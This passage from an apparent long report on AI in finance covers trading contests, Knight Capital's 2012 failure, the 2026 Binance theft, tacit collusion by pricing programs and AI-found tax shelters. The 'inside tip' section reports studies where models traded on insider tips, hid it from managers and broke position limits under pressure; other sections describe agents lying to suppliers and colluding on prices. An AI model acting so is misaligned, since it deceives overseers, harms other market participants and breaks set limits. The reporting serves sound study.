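Trading software can profit from better prediction, from speed or from reading more documents than anybody else. Suppose a retailer publishes unexpectedly good results. One fund's software forecast them from card payments and bought the shares a week earlier. A second fund's software reads the announcement and buys within milliseconds. A third fund's software has read thousands of suppliers' filings and found signs that the good results won't last, so it sells once the price has risen. These profits shrink when other traders can do the same.

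Once rivals have the same tool, they place the same orders at the same time and move the price before the first firm has finished trading. Say a forecast is worth 0.10% of each trade on average, and fees and other costs take 0.04%. On a $1 million trade, the firm keeps $600. If copying halves the forecast's value to 0.05%, the costs stay the same and the firm keeps only $100. The forecast has lost half its value, but the firm has lost five sixths of its profit. If the value halves again, each trade loses $150 on average. (This assumes that the rivals compete, which trading programs do not always do.)

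The firm may not notice the decline, because it takes many trades to distinguish a small average profit from luck. If the result of a single trade typically varies by 2% in either direction, the firm needs about 4,400 trades before an average profit of 0.06% is twice its standard error, which takes most of a year at 20 trades a day. An average profit of 0.01% would take 160,000 trades, or more than 30 years.

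Trading firms have a strong reason to deploy AI early. If rivals will copy an AI's forecast within six months, a firm that waits for clear proof that it works will miss the best profits. But a firm that trades sooner risks money on a forecast that may be worthless.

News loses its value even faster. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a simple rule on 2026 prices, buying a share for a day after good company news and betting against it after bad news. Matching headlines to prices by date made the rule seem to earn 0.32% per trade, but only because this allowed trades at the 4 p.m. close on news that came out that evening. When trades had to wait for the next opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. Wang found no measurable price move left to capture an hour after a headline appeared.

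### Contests with real money

Since October 2025 the research lab Nof1 has run Alpha Arena, a contest in which AI models trade with real money. In the first season, six models each received $10,000 and traded cryptocurrency for just over two weeks using the same prompts, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the final balances.

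| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost nearly 30% of their money. (Protos puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at 63%.)

In the next season, which ended in December 2025, newer versions of the two models that had done worst took the top two places. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four of the season's competitions. GPT-5.1 came second.

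Two weeks of results can't show whether they are better traders. A trader with no skill and an even chance of profit in each of the four competitions would make money in all of them one time in 16, or more often if the same rising market helped it in several. Among eight such traders, the chance that at least one would make money in all four is about 40%.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) reports a longer contest, in which 21 models made simulated trades at live prices for 50 days. The models with the highest scores on LMArena, a popular ranking of chatbots, did not reliably earn the highest returns. Because the prices were live, no model could have known them in advance, but nobody can repeat the same 50 days with a newer model.

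### Testing models that remember the past

A trading test that others can repeat has to use past prices, which a model may remember from its training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. A model that remembers 2022 prices could do well in a test on them without being able to predict new ones.

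Wang therefore tested six models both with real names and with the companies, dates and price levels disguised. The models traded 56 large American shares in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. They saw each headline only after it was published. To check for leaks of future information, Wang replaced all prices and news after a chosen day with random ones and confirmed that what the models received up to that day did not change.

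In the 2026 period, an S&P 500 index fund gained 12.1%. The models averaged between −0.6% and 8.1% in their disguised runs, while a simple trend-following rule made 19.0%. In 2022 every model did better than the index fund, which lost 18.6%, mainly because the models kept much of their money in cash. During the 2020 crash they sold near the bottom. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

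To separate skill from such effects, Wang calculated each run's alpha. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what an investor would have earned from the same exposure to the whole market and to common styles, such as holding fast-growing companies. None of the 91 runs had an alpha clearly different from zero, and the average was −2.3% a year. The models' trades did about as well as trades in random shares from the same industries. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

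The test could detect an alpha in a single run only if it was about 14% a year or more, so it could have missed a modest advantage in one model. The average over all the runs is better evidence, and it shows no sign of an advantage. But Wang tested small and mid-sized models, not the strongest ones of late 2026, and gave them only public information about very large companies, whose prices react quickly to news.

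### Bridgewater's fund

A professional fund can give its AI better data than that. Fortune (2024) reported that Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund firm, launched a $2 billion fund in July 2024 that relies on machine learning for its decisions. Bridgewater calls the system its "artificial investment associate".

In 2025 the firm's chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, said that the fund had done about as well as human-led strategies and had produced "unique alpha" unrelated to theirs. According to GMT8 Press, he did not disclose the return. If he is right, the fund is useful even without beating the human traders, because an investor who splits money equally between two unrelated strategies with the same return and the same risk gets that return with about 29% less risk. Outsiders can't check either claim without the fund's monthly returns.

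The fund had $3.3 billion in gross assets in March 2026, according to Hedge Funds List's *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP*. Its size can't substitute for those figures, because it may have grown through new investment or borrowing as well as trading profit.

Ordinary investors can also have AI trade for them. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance began letting agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on customers' accounts. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) warns that the service has no built-in limit on losses and leaves customers to set their own. An exchange earns fees whether or not its customers make money, so it has little reason to wait for evidence that the agents trade well.

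### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It contained no AI, only fixed rules. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, explains how the program failed:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
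2. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order. They did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work.
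4. On 1 August, from about 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
5. After the opening, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the setting activated Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders that it had already filled.
6. Staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

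In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades at Knight Capital. The company had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold another $3.15 billion it didn't own. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million. It later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. As a result, some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

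### The inside tip

Knight's program was following its old instructions. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested whether an AI trader would break the law without being told to. They had GPT-4, then a leading model, manage investments at a simulated firm under pressure to perform. GPT-4 received a tip about an unannounced merger. Trading on such a tip is illegal in the US. After any trade, GPT-4 had to report to its manager.

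GPT-4 used the tip about 75% of the time and then tried to hide this from its manager, according to Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure*. After lying, it repeated the lie about 90% of the time.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the experimenters supplied the role and the goal, so the test can't show that GPT-4 formed its own aim to deceive. The objection is fair as a point about the model's motives, but it is less reassuring for a firm. A firm also gives its agent a role and a goal, and a false report misleads the manager whatever caused it.

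Some later models behave the same way. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scenario with seven open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families, varying the instructions and the kind of pressure. An agent working alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. The rate rose to 68.2% in teams of three, where one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy and one decided, with none assigned to check the others. Both lone agents and teams hid the tip in about 91% of their reports on these trades.

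Extra training in honesty can reduce this deception, even when it includes no examples from the trading scenario. After the models received such training, the share of runs in which a team used the tip, hid it and kept lying under questioning fell from 62% to 15%.

A model can also obey a limit in a short test but break it in a longer one. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight models a limit on how much of a fund they could hold in one asset. When a user asked them outright to break it, they all refused. In a longer, 30-round test, the researchers raised the required return every ten rounds, until no permitted trade could reach it. All eight models obeyed the limit for the first ten rounds. In the next ten they broke it 87.5% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 broke it every time. When the required return stayed the same, no model broke the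 limit.

A firm that tried GPT-5.4 for ten rounds would have found it perfectly reliable, and would then have caused the failure by asking it for more profit. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, though GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) describes it as the largest crypto theft on record. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

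According to Binance's preliminary findings, summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers had prepared for months. They infected an employee's work computer through a fake job interview, then used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' computers. Nine days later, they used stolen login details to get into the system that authorises transfers.

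The findings do not attribute any of the transfers to the AI. dientuungdung.vn's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* (2026) stresses that the attackers used it to gain further access. The danger came from what the tool could access, so a better-behaved model might not have prevented the theft.

Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion and promised to cover the losses itself. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) says the company "recovered" 98% of the affected assets, but that is the share Binance replaced, not what it got back from the thieves.

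### What limits and human approval would have caught

An automatic limit would have helped Knight most. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit could have acted almost at once. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would have been $140,000.

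For a fast trading system, human approval is more useful before a release than during trading. Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one, but another technician could have checked the new code before the market opened and found the server that was missing it.

An automatic limit would also have blocked the oversized holdings in Ling and colleagues' test. It would probably have allowed GPT-4's insider trade, which could be of an ordinary size. A human approver might have missed that trade too if they had seen only the model's explanation. The control program's record is a safer source because it contains every message the agent has received. A compliance officer could search it for confidential tips before approving a trade, without relying on the agent's honesty.

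At Binance, an approval from one of the infected computers would have given no protection. A second person would have needed a separate device and login that the attackers couldn't reach. A transfer limit would have had to be enforced outside the system they had entered. Fakti.bg reports that the thieves could still transfer some funds after Binance had halted withdrawals, so the limit would also have had to cover every way of moving money.

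A limit on total withdrawals is hard to set for an exchange. When Binance reopened, it paid out $4.65 billion in nine and a half hours, according to dientuungdung.vn, so a low limit would have stopped honest customers as well. Delaying only large transfers to new recipients would affect fewer honest customers.

Trading firms have a similar reason to resist checks, which can delay trades. A delay of a few milliseconds can wipe out the profit of a fund that relies on being first, though it barely affects one that holds shares for months.

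## Trading and pricing programs that learn not to compete

Funds that trade on the same forecast move the price against one another, so together they would earn more if each traded less. Competing shops would likewise earn more if they all charged more. The agents in Vending-Bench acted as a cartel when they tried to arrange higher prices by email. Tacit collusion, by contrast, keeps prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message between competitors.

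### Why a high price can be stable

Suppose a town has two petrol stations, and each chooses a high or a low price every morning. Their daily profits depend on both choices:

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges the high price** | A $100, B $100 | A $30, B $130 |
| **A charges the low price** | A $130, B $30 | A $60, B $60 |

On any single day, A earns more by charging the low price, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so if they competed only once, both would charge the low price and earn $60.

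But the stations compete every day and can see each other's signs. Suppose each charges the high price if both charged the same price yesterday, and the low price otherwise. If A undercuts B on Monday, it earns an extra $30. On Tuesday both charge the low price, and A earns $40 less than it would have. On Wednesday both return to the high price. A loses $10 overall by undercutting, so it does better to keep charging the high price. The arrangement fails if B can't see A's price, or if A values $40 on Tuesday less than $30 on Monday.

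### How a program learns by trial and error

A program can find such a rule through reinforcement learning, in which it tries different actions and repeats those that earn the most. Q-learning is a simple version. The program keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation, and after every period it corrects the estimate it has just tested:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

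- **s** is the situation, or state, such as "both stations charged the high price yesterday".
- **a** is the action the program took, such as charging the low price.
- **Q(s, a)** is its estimate of all present and future profit from taking action a in state s.
- **π** is the profit it has just earned.
- **s′** is the state that follows, and **max Q(s′, a′)** is the highest estimate for any action a′ in that state.
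- **δ** is the discount factor, between 0 and 1: how much a dollar in the next period is worth now.
- **α** is the learning rate, between 0 and 1: how much weight the new result gets.

Suppose station A's program has a discount factor δ = 0.95 and a learning rate α = 0.15, and both stations charged the high price yesterday. Its estimate is $2,000 for the high price (the value of $100 a day for ever) and $2,040 for the low price, so it undercuts. It earns $130 and enters a state whose best estimate is $1,960. The estimate for undercutting becomes 0.85 × $2,040 + 0.15 × ($130 + 0.95 × $1,960) = $2,032.80. If the other estimates stay the same, this one falls below $2,000 after 12 attempts, and the program then chooses the high price, although it has no concept of a price war.

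The program also has to explore, which means choosing some actions at random. Otherwise it would never retry an action it had wrongly rated as poor. It usually explores less over time.

### Programs that set the price of goods

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which two Q-learning programs competed in a simulated market. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered only its own last price and its rival's. The programs could not send messages and had no instructions to cooperate.

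The researchers measured excess profit as Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ), where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ is the profit if the firms acted as a single monopolist. In the petrol example, πᴺ is $60 and πᴹ is $100, so an average profit of $90 gives a Δ of 75%.

The programs reached a Δ of 70% to 90%, depending on how they learned and explored. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. This punishment seems to have kept prices high, because Δ fell to 16% when the discount factor was only 0.35, which makes future punishment matter much less. Δ also fell with more competitors, to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

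### Programs that trade

In a financial market, a trader can't see exactly what its rivals have ordered. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning programs could still collude. Each period of their simulation had a new asset, such as an option about to expire, and four kinds of participant:

- Informed traders, usually two Q-learning programs, know what the asset will pay and decide how much to buy or sell.
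- Noise traders place random orders, for instance because they need cash.
- Investors who ignore news buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and random orders, but not who placed them, and sets the price.

Suppose an asset will pay $12 more than usual, and its price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares that the two informed traders buy. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8, and each earns 4,000 × $4 = $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each earns 3,000 × $6 = $18,000. But each trader then faces the same temptation as the petrol stations, because one who bought 4,500 shares while the other still bought 3,000 would earn $20,250 and leave the other with $13,500.

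Dou and colleagues measured excess profit the same way as Calvano and colleagues. With little random trading and many investors who ignored news, Δ was about 75%. Even a perfect cartel of two would earn only 12.5% more than competitors in the example above, so a high Δ can mean a modest gain in profit. The programs earned about 10% more than under competition.

The programs achieved this by punishing aggressive trading. In a market with little random trading, an unusually large price move suggests that somebody traded aggressively. After such a move, both programs traded aggressively too, which lost both of them money, and then returned to smaller orders. They ignored small moves. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the excess profit disappeared.

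Punishment stops working when random orders obscure all the others. It also fails when few investors ignore news. In that case, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders, so informed traders must trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and it is hard to tell from the price what each of them did. The programs still earned excess profits in both kinds of market because they all made the same mistake.

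Say that buying 4,000 shares earns $16,000 on average, but random orders can turn this into a large loss. A program that loses heavily on its first few attempts gives large orders a low estimate and stops placing them, so it gets no further results that could correct the estimate. After a lucky start, it would keep placing them and later results would correct its estimate. This affects large orders most because their results vary most. Both programs end up trading too cautiously, which happens to raise their joint profit. When the researchers made one of them trade more aggressively for a period, the other didn't react.

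Dou and colleagues call the punishment "artificial intelligence" and the shared error "artificial stupidity". Both make market prices less accurate. In the example, the price rises by $6 instead of $8 when the asset is worth $12 more, so anyone who sells then gets $2 less per share. The market also becomes less liquid, meaning an order of a given size moves the price further.

This makes the programs hard to regulate. Limiting their memory could stop them from punishing each other for competing, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could also make the learning errors worse.

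### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

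In a summary with the same main title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), two of the researchers report that adoption raised a station's margin by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. For a station earning 8 cents a litre, a 40% rise would add about 3 cents to the price.

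Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test. A station might buy the software because its market is changing, so the researchers used adoption across the station's brand to separate the software's effect from local conditions.

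Where every station had adopted a pricing program, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This looks like the punishment for price cuts in the simulations. But the study can't show what the programs had learned or whether competing stations had bought the same one.

### Language models

Unlike Q-learning programs, which start with no knowledge of markets, language models have been trained on text that discusses pricing. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claim to have run the first experiments on whether such models collude without being told to. They put GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market and told them to maximise long-run profit. Lee reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) that the agents reached high prices within a few dozen periods, and that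 small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were.

Lee ran a similar test with four firms and cheap models from four developers. When all four firms used the same model, Claude reached 79% of the possible excess profit, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT reached none, but its customers did not benefit, because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level and so many buyers stopped buying that profits fell.

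Whether pricing agents keep prices high also depends on how a firm uses them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every period and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. When agents saw a summary of past results and updated their pricing only every 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level. A firm might choose the second arrangement just to save on AI fees, which would also benefit its customers.

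### Slow learning, simple markets and identical programs

The Q-learning programs may learn too slowly to matter. Calvano's programs took about 850,000 periods to learn, on average, at typical settings, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. Dou's took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, which is between six hours and 19 months at one trade per millisecond around the clock.

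Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before the programs finish learning, and that firms can train them in a simulation first. But advance training helps less with pricing than with a game like chess, because each pair of programs settles into its own pattern. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The objection that learning is slow is much weaker for language models, which need no training in the particular market.

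A second objection is that the simulated markets are too simple. When Calvano and colleagues added random changes in demand, Δ stayed at 70% or more, but it fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left at random. The kind of program may matter more than the market. Bichler and colleagues paired seven other standard learning methods in a market where both firms sold identical goods, and prices ended near cost in 25 of 28 pairings. Calvano's Q-learning programs still reached a Δ of 77% with identical goods. It's impossible to say how common tacit collusion is without knowing which programs real firms use. The German study is therefore evidence that it can happen outside a simulation, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

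The simulated competitors are also often designed to be alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that collusion is harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. In the petrol example, one station that gives little weight to future profits would be enough to start a price war. But in Lee's experiment, markets with a mixture of models were on average about as collusive as those with a single model. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive.

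Dou and colleagues gave all their traders the same program, and say that this helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. They expect real firms to end up with similar programs anyway, partly because many build on the same underlying AI models. They also argue that a trader would hesitate to adopt a better program, since its rivals would upgrade theirs in response until nobody made much profit. That argument is plausible for two funds that watch each other closely. With many funds, one could profit from better software for a while before the others noticed, especially if the others' programs only traded cautiously and did not retaliate.

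Some critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers deny any agreement or intent. Hadfield and Koh cite research suggesting that high prices can come from too little exploration, and that forcing programs to explore more brings prices down. Calvano and colleagues, however, maintain in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion. Their definition requires a system of reward and punishment, so Dou's timid trading programs may not be colluding under it, though other investors lose money whether or not they are.

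### Why cartel law fits badly

A cartel case requires evidence of an agreement. Emails between Vending-Bench agents proposing a minimum price would be good evidence, but two Q-learning programs leave no such evidence. Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries a firm that independently adopts pricing software does not break competition law, even if prices then rise.

The law concentrates on communication partly because high prices can have innocent causes, such as higher costs, and because nobody can read the pricing rule in a manager's mind. But authorities can test a program, and Clark and Ershov suggest they could run it in a simulation, cut a rival's price and see whether the program retaliates. This test would miss Dou's timid trading programs, which don't retaliate. For language models, Bichler and colleagues advise authorities to examine the model, its instructions and how the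 firm has set up the agent.

Even when tacit collusion is proven, it may be unclear which firm to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest prices, but Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and earned more. A fine for the firm that led prices up would not penalize the firms that gained most.

The law is easier to apply when competitors share a supplier. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. By 2023, the company faced more than 20 lawsuits claiming that landlords had used its software to coordinate rents, according to Clark and Ershov. The US Justice Department sued in 2024, alleging that RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords to make its recommendations.

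RealPage agreed to settle the Justice Department's case in November 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. Under the proposed terms, its software could no longer use competing landlords' confidential data when recommending rents. RealPage could still train its models on such data if the data was at least 12 months old. It would also have to accept a court-appointed monitor and change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents.

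Two states passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among competing owners. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries and applies to pricing tools that two or more firms use and that rely on competitors' data. Firms may not use such a tool as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coerce another firm into following its recommendations. If two petrol stations used separate programs, and each program learned from the prices on the other station's roadside sign that undercutting doesn't pay, the stations would probably break neither law.

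## Finding ways to pay less tax: the Shelter Check experiments

Tax advisers look for gaps in the law, like the one that allows tacit collusion. They often find these gaps by combining rules that are harmless on their own, and researchers have tested whether AI can do the same.

### How a loss can exist only on paper

Income tax applies to profits minus losses, so a loss lowers the tax bill of anyone with profits to set it against. At a tax rate of 25%, a loss of $80 saves $20. A tax shelter can give a taxpayer an $80 loss that actually costs them far less than $80.

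For example, a foreign investor might buy an asset for $100 and see its value drop to $20. The investor pays no US tax and so can't use the $80 loss, but an American taxpayer could. The investor puts the asset into a trust. Under one rule, the trust takes over the asset's "basis", the cost that counts for tax purposes, which is still $100. Under another rule, a person with the sole power to claim a trust's contents counts as their owner. After a few more steps, the American has this power over a smaller trust that holds the asset, while the investor keeps rights worth $20. When the trust sells the asset for $20, the American reports a loss of $80.

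The shelter uses both rules to avoid tax, although the first is meant to stop people from erasing a taxable gain by moving an asset into a trust, and the second is meant to stop them from hiding income in trusts they control.

Some combinations of tax breaks hold up in court. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) describes how owners of exporting businesses had their tax-free retirement accounts buy a special type of export company, whose commissions Congress had exempted from tax. The business deducted the commissions it paid to that company, and the retirement accounts collected them untaxed. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, objected, but an appeals court allowed the arrangement because Congress had enacted both tax breaks. Courts reject other combinations as having no substance beyond the tax saving. Tax evasion is different because it typically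 involves fraud, such as lying to the IRS.

### Software that checks the law for gaps

No adviser can know all of US tax law, let alone try out all the combinations of its rules. Blair-Stanek and colleagues counted more than 1.7 million words in the tax code and 11 million in the Treasury's regulations. They proposed a program called Shelter Check, which would check a draft law, regulation or court opinion for ways to combine it with existing law to avoid tax. The government could then close any loophole it found before anybody used it.

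A 1974 IRS ruling shows what such a program might catch. It set a company's basis in certain shares at zero. A low basis means a larger taxable gain when the owner sells, so the ruling looked bad for taxpayers, but decades later the accounting firm PwC found a use for it.

Suppose an American company has $100 million in a foreign subsidiary. If the subsidiary paid the money to its parent as a dividend, the parent would owe up to $35 million at the 35% corporate rate of the time. If the subsidiary bought American shares instead, the parent would be taxed on the shares' tax basis. Under PwC's strategy, the subsidiary put the cash into a new American company in exchange for that company's shares, in a way the 1974 ruling seemed to cover. The shares had a basis of zero, so the taxable amount was zero, and the cash was in the United States. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the strategy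 became known.

Checking new law takes far less work than searching all existing law. If there are 100,000 existing legal texts and a shelter combines two texts, checking a new text takes 100,000 comparisons, while searching the existing texts takes almost five billion. At one cent per comparison, checking the new text would cost $1,000 and searching the existing ones about $50 million. A government that checks its drafts would therefore spend far less than advisers who search the whole body of law, although advisers can also check each new law once it is public.

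### Tests on 36 known strategies

To test whether AI could do any of this, the same researchers wrote up 36 known US tax strategies for *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). Most came from the IRS's public register of abusive transactions, which leaves out the details a taxpayer would need to copy them. Each strategy took a tax lawyer at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify. Each file contains the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation, the goals, the steps and an explanation of why they might work.

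The researchers asked the models about two legal standards. A strategy is "viable" if it has a reasonable basis in the law, which may be enough to avoid penalties when the taxpayer discloses the strategy. It is "correct" if it would win in court. Many shelters are viable but not correct, and the taxpayers who use them hope to avoid an audit.

A useful checker also has to recognise a strategy that fails, so the researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies to make it fail. In the trust example, they gave the foreign investor the power over the smaller trust, so the American has no loss to claim. A competent lawyer would reject all 36 altered versions under either standard. The table shows how many strategies each model called viable when judging without the lawyer's explanation.

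| Model | Original strategies accepted (of 36) | Altered strategies accepted (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 34 | 14 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 35 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 36 | 31 |

The researchers revised the altered steps until the first three models called none of the altered strategies "correct", so this was not an independent result. They made these revisions because the models kept inventing facts that would make a broken strategy work.

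This tendency to agree makes the models poor filters. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 strategies and only ten are sound. At the rates in the table, Claude 4 would accept nearly all ten sound strategies and 50 of the 90 unsound ones, so about one in six of the strategies it approved would be sound. With o3, it would be one in four. An owner who asked the same kind of model to invent a shelter and then check it would have the problem that Anthropic had with Claudius and Seymour Cash.

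The models did a little better at filling in one missing step of a strategy. The best model got slightly more than half of the 144 steps exactly right.

### Inventing a whole strategy

In the hardest test, the models received only the legal texts, the situation and the goals, and had to work out all the steps themselves. A tax lawyer graded the answers. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 working strategies in 36 attempts, and Claude 3.5 produced seven.

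These success rates depend on the help the models had, because someone who already knew the answer had selected the relevant passages from millions of words of law. If a lawyer needs ten hours at $1,000 an hour to check a proposal, and 11 in 36 work, each working strategy costs about $33,000 to find. That is cheap for a company that hopes to save millions. But if only one proposal in 1,000 works when nobody has selected the passages, the cost rises to $10 million. The company would then need a checker that is much cheaper than a lawyer and much less likely than Claude 4 to accept proposals that don't work.

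Both models date from 2024, and the models in the checking tests date from 2024 and 2025. All are far behind the best systems of late 2026, so the figures are a better guide to what the task involves than to how well AI can do it now.

### The strategy that o1-preview invented

One of o1-preview's 11 strategies appeared to be new. The researchers searched court decisions, IRS documents and other material and found no earlier description of it. The strategy uses a common trust fund, which pools the money of several investors, and a straddle, a pair of bets in which one gains exactly what the other loses.

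Say that a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, other investors own 10%, and each bet is now $100 up or down:

1. The fund closes the losing bet. The $100 loss goes to the investors in proportion to their shares, so the taxpayer reports a loss of $90.
2. The other investors put more money into the fund, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 10%.
3. Later in the same year, the fund closes the winning bet. The taxpayer reports only $10 of the $100 gain.

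The taxpayer has a net loss of $80 for tax purposes, which saves $20 at a 25% rate. But the two bets cancelled out, and the other investors paid a fair price for their new shares, so the taxpayer is no poorer.

Congress had already restricted an older trick, in which a taxpayer closed the losing bet in December and the winning one in January to postpone tax for a year. The o1-preview strategy avoids the restriction because the fund closes both bets in the same year.

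The strategy also has two practical problems. First, if the fund is worth $1,000 and the taxpayer's share is worth $900, the fund must grow to $9,000 for that share to be only 10%, so the other investors have to contribute $8,000. Second, those investors have to report $80 more in gains than in losses. If they pay tax at the same 25% rate, they owe the $20 that the taxpayer saved, and the treasury loses nothing. The strategy therefore needs rich partners who pay little or no tax.

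The lawyer gave this strategy the top grade, but the researchers later judged that it was "probably a loser in court" and posed little danger to the Treasury (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*). They still called it a wake-up call.

The two judgements are compatible because the grade depended on whether the strategy worked under the legal texts in the prompt, while a judge can also apply broad doctrines, such as judging a transaction by its substance instead of its form. Some of the other 17 "working" strategies might fail in court for the same reason.

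### Why a losing strategy can still pay

A tax strategy that would lose in court harms the company using it only if the case reaches court. Suppose a shelter saves a company $20 million, the chance of an audit is 10%, and a company that is caught must repay the tax plus a 20% penalty. The expected gain before interest and fees is $20 million − 0.1 × $24 million = $17.6 million.

US law requires taxpayers to report certain types of transactions to the IRS. If reporting this shelter removed the penalty but raised the chance of an audit to 90%, the expected gain would fall to $2 million ($20 million − 0.9 × $20 million), which might well be less than the adviser's fee.

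This is why Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed in 2022 that taxpayers should have to report any strategy found with an AI tool that is not available to the public. They were worried about secret systems at the large accounting firms. But the first published AI strategy came from o1-preview, which any paying ChatGPT customer could use, so the proposed rule would not have covered it. The researchers think existing rules would probably require anyone using the strategy to report it anyway.

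Extending the rule to all AI could also bring the IRS many reports about harmless plans, because advisers now use AI for ordinary research. A rule based on what a transaction does, such as giving one investor most of a fund's losses and few of its gains, would be easier to enforce than one based on how someone thought of it.

### What the $600 billion measures

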